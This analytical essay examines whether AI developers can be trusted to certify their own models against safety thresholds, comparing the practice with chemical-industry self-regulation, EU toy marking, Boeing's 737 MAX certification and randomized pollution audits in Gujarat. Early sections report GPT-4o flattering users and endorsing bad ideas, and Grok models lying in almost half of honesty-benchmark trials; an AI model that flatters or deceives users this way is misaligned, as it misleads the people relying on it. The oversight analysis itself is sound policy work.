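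OpenAI has twice gone ahead with a launch despite concerns among its own staff. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a planned launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The article relied partly on anonymous sources and did not show that the model had crossed any of OpenAI's thresholds.

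In the second case, which OpenAI described itself, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse some of their worst ideas. Before the launch, some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but formal evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good. OpenAI launched the update, withdrew it within days, and later wrote that overriding the testers had been "the wrong call". This product decision did not involve any of OpenAI's catastrophic-risk thresholds, but the company gave more weight to favourable test results than to human warnings it found hard to measure. It also had no specific test for flattery, which could have settled the matter.

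xAI avoided vague wording by setting a numerical condition. Its framework of August 2025 allowed it to deploy a model whose dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 scored 43% and passed. In November 2025 one version of its successor, Grok 4.1, scored 49% and also passed, although it was less honest than the model it replaced. An outside auditor could have confirmed both results without difficulty. The weakness was in the limit, which xAI had chosen itself and which would admit a model that lied almost half the time in the test.

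### When developers chose the stricter answer

Developers sometimes resolve doubts against their own interests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, well below the fivefold gain that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk. The company had ruled out the threshold for every earlier model but decided that it could not clearly do so for Opus 4, so it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

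OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability was the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Google built a similar precaution into its framework by setting an alert threshold below each critical level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

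These cases are counterexamples to the idea that self-interest always decides the outcome, but caution required fairly little of the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both had the extra safeguards ready and released their products anyway, so caution meant some engineering work and some wrongly refused requests, but not the loss of ten weeks of sales. There is less evidence about what a developer does when the cautious answer would stop a release altogether.

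Anthropic's internal model, which it calls "Model 2", is a possible example. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model line, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. It also reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might be keeping Model 2 internal because it was dangerous, because it was specialised for internal work, or because the company did not want to help competitors. Anthropic continued to use the model in its own research, where it could still contribute to the acceleration.

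The 2025 decisions also provide a standard for judging later ones. With Opus 4, Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that it had been. In August 2026, Anthropic privately considered it plausible that it had exceeded the factor of two, but publicly reported that it had not. Under a rule that a threshold counts as crossed whenever crossing it cannot be ruled out, Anthropic would have reported the opposite.

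### Rewriting the threshold

A developer near a threshold can also change the threshold. In the earlier model of a false certificate, raising the limit by two had the same effect as biasing the reading of the evidence by two. Outsiders can at least see a change to the limit, provided the company publishes the old version alongside the new one.

Anthropic first set a single threshold for automated research that covered both replacing an entry-level researcher and dramatically accelerating progress. In March 2025 it split this into two levels with different safeguards, explaining that the change gave more detail about what each would require. That May, eight days before releasing Opus 4 under its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. These are employees with lasting access to the systems that handle a model's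 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The new version may have been a more realistic description of what the company could defend against, but it also made the standard easier to meet shortly before Anthropic needed to meet it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3 of its policy replaced the promise with public goals, regular Risk Reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that nothing in the new policy was a commitment. Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be correct, but a developer under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to find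 it convincing.

When OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic-risk category, although it had rated several models "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which the old framework allowed a release. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

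Some revisions are improvements. Early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and a company that could never relax a rule would have a reason to write a weak one. Mowshowitz makes that point in his review of the August report, but argues that the bar for changing a rule should be much higher when a particular model is about to break it. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. This would be sensible if developers judged their models impartially, but a biased developer would also rewrite the threshold, mistakenly believing that the model was harmless.

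The timing of a revision can help outsiders judge why a company made it. A company that changes a limit before it has any test results cannot be fitting the limit to a particular model. If it makes the change after seeing the results, readers need to know whether the model would have passed under the old limit.

### The case for letting developers judge

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic and interviewed staff about fifteen times, but it still depended on the company's records and did not try the unreleased models itself. An outsider could easily misread an odd test result that the model's engineers would recognise at once. This is a strong reason to have developers gather and explain the evidence, but a weaker reason to let them decide what it means. Anthropic's staff knew their model well, and the survey was still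 a poor way to measure the risk.

Self-certification is also quick. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. A delay that long would cost the invented model that earns $20 million a week about $150 million in sales. METR's judgment on the models of 15 July appeared nearly four months later, when Anthropic already had newer ones. Those reviews did not have to meet a release deadline, and a certifier who followed a model throughout its training might finish much sooner. But if outside review is slow enough, it will often cover a model that the company has already replaced.

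Anthropic said it had redacted METR's study to protect information that could help other developers accelerate. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The concern is partly commercial and partly about safety, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help less careful companies do the same. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but developers can still show it to an outside judge who has agreed to keep it secret. METR read Anthropic's private estimate under such an agreement.

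The last advantage is that the developer alone is responsible for the decision. A developer that certifies its own model cannot blame an auditor for approving it, while a shared decision can leave each party assuming that the other checked. But clear responsibility changes behaviour only if someone can hold the developer accountable. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz noted that it did not request one for the August report, and METR's reviews went ahead because Anthropic agreed to them.

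## Self-declaration in chemicals, consumer products and aircraft

AI developers have been judging their own thresholds for only about three years, too short a time to know how often they get it wrong. Chemical companies, toymakers and aircraft manufacturers have vouched for their own work for decades, and outsiders have been able to check some of the results.

### The chemical industry's promise

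In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to join.

The programme had more than 100 management practices but did not require specific results. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each decided how large the reduction would be, and a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the findings. No outsider had to verify them. One of the association's board members called the approach "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling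 short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. American law requires larger factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so they could follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members.

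Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain. It lost statistical significance when the researchers looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, but few companies did either, so that test was weak. None of the analyses showed members improving faster than non-members.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. The faster progress after 1990 came mainly from non-members, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

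Their contrasting case was the American nuclear industry, whose own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had a reputation for reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had far fewer companies to watch and the backing of a government regulator. It gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant on two occasions, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

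According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, and there were calls for independent oversight. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, so researchers could study what a third party added to a system that had relied on self-assessment.

Two studies of third-party certification in the chemical industry detected no benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared plants owned by members of a voluntary program with other chemical plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,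 studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement, but emissions are easier to measure.

A likely explanation is that the certifiers were checking management practices rather than pollution. If a programme sets no limit on pollution, an honest certifier can confirm that a dirty plant has all the required practices. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes have both impartial checks and some outside power to discipline members. Responsible Care had added only the checks. The White House accord has much the same design, since its external auditors will check whether a company's controls work as the company intends.

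### What the CE mark means

European law lets most toymakers approve their own products. The maker assesses hazards such as choking, burns and poisonous chemicals, and shows that the toy meets the legal safety requirements, usually by following detailed technical standards written by European standards bodies. It puts the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and prints the letters CE on the toy. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration, as the European Commission's *Toy safety* page explains, and does not mean that an official has looked at the toy.

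Any official checks come after the maker's declaration. The maker must keep the declaration for at least ten years and normally has 30 days to supply the documents if authorities demand them, according to the Luxembourg government's guide *Toy Safety in the EU*. Authorities can also buy the toy, test it, and order it off the market if it fails. A maker must use a notified body, a certifier designated by an EU member state, mainly when no suitable standard covers the hazard or the maker has not followed the standards. Only about 3% of toys go through a notified body, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023).

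Official figures do not show whether self-declaration works well or badly for toys. Between 2016 and May 2022, 43% of the toys that authorities inspected in depth broke the rules, and more than half of those failures involved real safety risks. In a 2021 exercise that tested plastic toys from web shops outside the EU, 84% failed. Inspectors deliberately pick toys that look suspicious, so these rates cannot be applied to toys in general. For the failure rate across the whole market, the Commission used a range of 3% to 20% by value, which is too wide to show which is true.

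Border statistics have the opposite problem, because officials never examine most parcels. APA-OTS's *Österreichischer Zoll positives Beispiel für effektive Produktkontrollen* (2026) reported that in 2025 European authorities rejected about 10 of every million products imported from outside the EU, while Austria rejected one in 5,146, nearly 20 times the average. At Austria's rate, the EU would have turned away about 1.2 million items instead of about 60,000. Some of the difference may come from what Austrians buy, but the Commission credited Austria's controls. If so, a low rejection rate can mean that officials check too few products.

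In 2023 the Commission considered sending about 20% of new toys to notified bodies for assessment. Most consumer groups and public authorities supported the idea, and most companies opposed it. Outside assessment would cost only slightly more than self-certification, at about €4,500 per model compared with €4,000, but companies said it could delay a launch by four to six months. The Commission expected little benefit. Makers who already obeyed the rules would pay for the assessment, while rogue traders would ignore the new rule as they did the existing ones, because it would not make them more likely to be caught.

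It preferred a digital product passport, an online record that contains the maker's declaration and that customs computers can look for on every imported toy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), which applies from August 2030, adopts the passport and keeps self-declaration. The automatic check will catch sellers who have no paperwork, but inspectors will still have to test toys to find out whether the declarations are true.

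### Compulsory laboratory tests in the United States

After a wave of recalls of toys containing lead paint, the United States passed a law in 2008 requiring makers and importers of children's products to have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted. According to the CPSC's *FAQs*, the laboratory only supplies the results, and the manufacturer or importer then issues the certificate.

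That is less of a weakness than it would be for AI, because the limits leave little to interpret. For example, the accessible parts of a toy may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. A manufacturer whose toy contains 300 can hardly argue that it complies, and would probably need a laboratory to report the wrong number to get a false certificate.

In 2022 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) withdrew its approval from two testing laboratories classed as independent, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. One had issued false test reports. The other had fraudulently used a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports. Before approving a laboratory owned by a manufacturer, the CPSC checks the laboratory's violation record. It does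 not routinely do this for the 606 independent laboratories, although they may also want to please the manufacturers who pay them. Of the CPSC's 21 investigations of laboratories between 2014 and August 2025, 19 began with information from outsiders.

The American system depends on later checks almost as much as the European one. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country in fiscal year 2024, and the CPSC had staff at only 23 of 328 ports as of August 2025. Inspectors there use handheld devices to screen toys for lead and other toxic substances, and products that exceed the limits still turn up. The CPSC has also never carried out the review of its lead limits that the law requires every five years, so a toy can pass an honest test against an outdated limit.

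It is hard to say whether compulsory testing makes American toys safer than European ones. American and European inspectors both target suspicious products but select them differently, so any difference in failure rates would mostly reflect how the products were selected. A fair comparison would need random samples from both markets, tested against the same limits.

The Commission's main argument against outside certification of toys carries much less weight for AI. European companies launch nearly 79,000 new toy models a year, and many sellers are small, foreign and hard to trace. Only a handful of companies, all well known, build the most capable AI models. A regulator could therefore examine every important release, and a developer could not easily skip a compulsory assessment.

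### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. Checking every part would take far more engineers than the FAA has, so the law allows it to delegate much of the work. A large manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members when the company developed the 737 MAX, while the FAA office that supervised it had fewer than 50 staff.

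The manufacturer first proposes certification plans, each listing the rules that apply to part of the aircraft and how the company will show that the part meets them. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. For a delegated plan, a member of the company's unit examines the tests and analyses and decides whether the design complies. The FAA relies on those decisions when it issues the certificate.

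Delegation had a good safety record, with accidents on American passenger airlines killing one passenger between March 2009 and the end of 2018. The FAA tended to delegate more as a project went on. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, but had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

One of the new features was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS was software that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design it worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds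 and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could then activate it, and it could activate repeatedly.

Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. In the same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, believing that MCAS activated only in rare high-speed conditions.

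The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described earlier omissions. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA never learned of it. In 2013 Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed.

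Pilot training requirements mattered to sales of the MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions before flying it.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. This second failure was the government's own, because the FAA already knew about MCAS when it made the lenient decision to keep the MAX flying.

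### Pressure, penalties and reform

Boeing had some warning of problems with its arrangement. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns. Both surveys suggest that people with doubts had reasons to keep quiet, though neither shows that anyone approved a design they thought was unsafe.

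Deception seems to explain only part of why the MAX certificate was false. In a 2021 settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one prosecutors put on trial. The four-second assumption looks more like sincere error, since it followed FAA guidance and many engineers accepted it. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved on training. The risk of such a loss did not prevent the false certificate, probably because most of the people involved did not think they were taking that risk.

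In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Information had reached the agency in fragments, through separate groups. A general difficulty with delegation is that a regulator should keep the most dangerous questions for itself but may depend on the manufacturer to find out which ones they are.

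Congress tried to fix these problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act kept delegation but changed it in several ways:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and assign its own staff to advise them.
- Managers who interfere with those employees can face fines.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without the pilot's input.
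- Before delegating a decision on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The employees still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

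### Which conditions hold for AI

Self-certification seems safest when defects show quickly, outsiders can test the product cheaply, false certificates carry serious penalties, and a regulator can question the evidence. The cases met these conditions to different degrees, and AI meets them only in part.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | EU toys | 737 MAX | Most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
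| Defects show quickly | Rarely | Choking hazards do, most chemical ones do not | No, the first crash came 17 months after entry into service | Some do, but rare or gradual harms may not |
| Cheap independent test | Partly, through emissions reports required by law | Yes, about €740 per inspection | No | For some safeguards, if the tester has access |
| Real penalties | None from the association | Removal from sale, if inspectors find the toy | Very large, but only after the crashes | Small so far compared with the possible gain |
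| Regulator able to question the evidence | Not within the programme | Yes, for the few toys it selects | Yes, but it lacked key facts | In the EU since August 2026, but not at federal level in the United States |

Some AI defects appear soon after release, as GPT-4o's flattery did. But if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, there may be no sign of it until an attack, and a gradual acceleration of AI research may never produce a single event that proves a certificate false. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find these harms, because they are more like slow poisoning from a toy than choking on one.

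A few conditions are easy to test. An outsider with access to a model could send it 500 dangerous requests fairly quickly and compare the result with the developer's. There is no similarly easy test of whether a model could replace a researcher. European law generally lets toy makers certify their own products when an agreed standard covers the hazard, and requires an outside assessment when none does. Under that rule, a developer might certify its own defences against known attacks, but someone else would have to judge whether its model could automate research.

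Penalties are weak for now. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the hypothetical model that earns $20 million a week would earn that much in about eight hours. Lawsuits or lost customers could cost a developer much more after a disaster, but the same threat did not prevent disaster at Boeing.

The regulator's ability to question the evidence may matter most, because the regulator can use it before harm occurs. The FAA had legal authority, detailed rules and decades of experience, but it still missed the change to MCAS because nobody had told the right people. An AI regulator would start with less experience and a technology that changes faster. It would need developers to report unfavourable test results and late design changes without being asked, and enough staff of its own to understand those reports.

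## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from pollution audits

One alternative to self-certification is to make companies hire an outside auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has required this of many polluting factories since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), to measure how accurate the auditors' reports were and whether choosing and paying auditors differently would improve them.

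### The old audit market

Gujarat's High Court introduced the scheme because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Under the scheme, a factory hired a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. The dirtiest factories had to use engineering colleges instead, and the study excluded those factories.

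The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

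But the factory chose the auditor and paid the bill. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

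The board did not trust the reports and made little use of them, so manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the scheme. The court refused in 2010 and, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), ordered the board to make sure that the data did not "collect dust in the archives".

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers drew lots to decide which plants would move to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. That put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

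1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are second, independent measurements of something an auditor has already reported on. They repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, arriving unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
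4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

To set the second year's pay, the researchers gave each auditor a score. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings for that pollutant. They averaged the results for six measures of water pollution and three of air pollution separately, then took the average of the two. A score of zero meant that the auditor matched the back-checks overall, and a score of −1 meant that the auditor's readings were one standard deviation too low. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000, so the bonuses cost nothing extra. The formula has a weakness, which is that overstating one pollutant can cancel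 out understating another.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system. Those plants' auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

### How false the reports were

The starkest results are for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the back-checks showed that 59% did.

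Auditors also reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had, as well as more dirty ones. Auditors who took real measurements and altered only the bad ones would have reported the very clean plants accurately, so many of these readings were probably invented.

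Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their equipment more cleanly that day, while the back-checks were unannounced. That could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but not why so many reports gave readings just under the limit. Factories in the new system also knew the date of each audit, but their gap was much smaller.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

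Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

### Cleaner factories, up to a point

When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top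 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face serious penalties from the board. Fewer than 10% of readings between 1 and 1.5 times the limit led to a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's electricity, compared with more than 70% of readings above 10 times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the plants expected a serious penalty.

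About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report in the first year, despite the threat of closure. The researchers suspected that especially dirty plants in the old system were avoiding audits.

The researchers estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They called these figures "far from definitive", partly because they counted only some of what factories spent on cleaning up.

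### Which change did the work?

The experiment does not directly show the effect of each change, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have meant splitting the 473 plants into groups too small to give clear results.

The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the factory still chooses, the factory can pick a lenient one. If a lottery chooses the auditor but the fee is less than the cost of the work, the auditor may skip the measurements. If the fee is higher but there are no back-checks, the auditor can keep the extra money and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the factory. Back-checks are weaker if factories still do the hiring, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

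When bonuses for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. That suggests the bonuses helped, provided nothing else changed at the same time. But auditors in the new system had reported more pollution from the beginning, so the first three changes had some effect without the bonuses.

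Back-checks may also work by themselves. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Higher income alone probably made little difference, since audit firms that worked in both systems had the extra money and still reported less honestly in the old one.

The evidence is therefore strong for the package as a whole and much weaker for any part of it. A government that adopted random assignment without the back-checks could not count on an 80% fall in false reports. The old system was also very bad, so a market with fewer invented numbers would probably gain less from the same reforms.

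### The reform since 2015

The board adopted a permanent version on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. This version kept random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie does not mention pay for accuracy. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which factory. The factories now pay a fixed charge themselves. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reported that the board was still allotting auditors "through randomization" in an April 2020 order.

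It is less clear that the reports have stayed accurate. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined reports on 26 industrial plants from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 audit of air pollution control in Gujarat, found that the auditors' readings did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. This is weaker evidence than the experiment's back-checks, because CAG did not say whether the auditors' figures were too low and because pollution varies from day to day.

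Only six of the 26 reports assessed the total pollution a plant emitted, and five of those calculated it incorrectly. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and it did not publish the reports. It was also short of staff, because the state had cut its permanent posts from 728 to 505 in 2018 while its workload was growing. Auditors were still assigned at random, but the checking that was supposed to accompany this seems to have weakened.

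India has since copied part of the design. Its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules in August 2025 that require random assignment of environmental auditors and forbid them to audit a project on which they have advised. But the rules also allow auditors to take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. They leave fees to later guidelines and, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to 'supplement' monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out, do not address the conflict of interest that arises from who pays. In March 2026 the government chose an agency to run the scheme, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council was still preparing the application forms for auditors in late May, so it is too early to judge the results.

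### Car inspections, factory audits and bond ratings

Studies of other markets help to separate the effects of competition and payment, although none of the three below assigned auditors at random.

Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. The state restricted what stations could charge, so they had little room to compete on price. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Some stations seem to have been lenient because drivers who wanted a pass could easily go elsewhere. Encouraging more firms to enter a certification market could therefore make certificates less reliable, at least if clients choose their own certifiers.

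Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer of its goods did. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, so payment might not explain the whole difference. Auditors also reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, or if their team had less training, had less experience or was all male. An independent auditor can still miss problems through inexperience, and improving training may cost less than changing who pays.

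The clearest evidence on payment comes from bond ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that two agencies, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, gave to the same bonds. When Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds but Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

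Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy cannot easily explain the change. Ratings rose only for bonds where the agency had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since Standard & Poor's may have been too harsh before. But Duflo and colleagues cite a later study of complex debt in which one agency's internal monitoring team judged more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

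### Ways to cut the tie

Each of the following arrangements removes some of the client's influence over its certifier, at a price.

| Arrangement | What the client can no longer do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lot | Choose a lenient certifier | The certifier may lack the right expertise, and good work wins it no extra clients |
| Assignment by an agency | Choose a lenient certifier | The agency needs expert staff, and companies may lobby it |
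| Pooled levy | Withhold the fee or offer a larger one | Somebody must set the fee and divide the bill, and too low a fee encourages skimping |
| Fixed term without dismissal | Punish a critical report by hiring someone else | The client may be stuck with a poor certifier, and each new one must learn the business |
| Ban on other business | Offer consulting work as a reward | Fewer firms qualify, and those that do may charge more |

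Term limits for certifiers are a weak protection if clients choose the replacement. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. An auditor who had to give up one factory could still use a reputation for leniency to win another. European law generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, but the companies choose the next firm. Term limits work better if someone else appoints the certifier and the client cannot end the appointment early.

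Banning auditors from doing other business with their clients leaves a similar gap, because they still earn a fee for the audit itself. The professional auditors who favoured an imaginary client did so with no consulting work at stake.

Governments have rarely taken the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex bonds, but the final law replaced the board with a requirement to study the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly. Companies that benefit from choosing their auditor have a strong reason to defend the practice, but they also have fair objections to a lottery. A certifier assigned at random might have poor security or work closely with a rival, which would put the company's secrets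 at risk.

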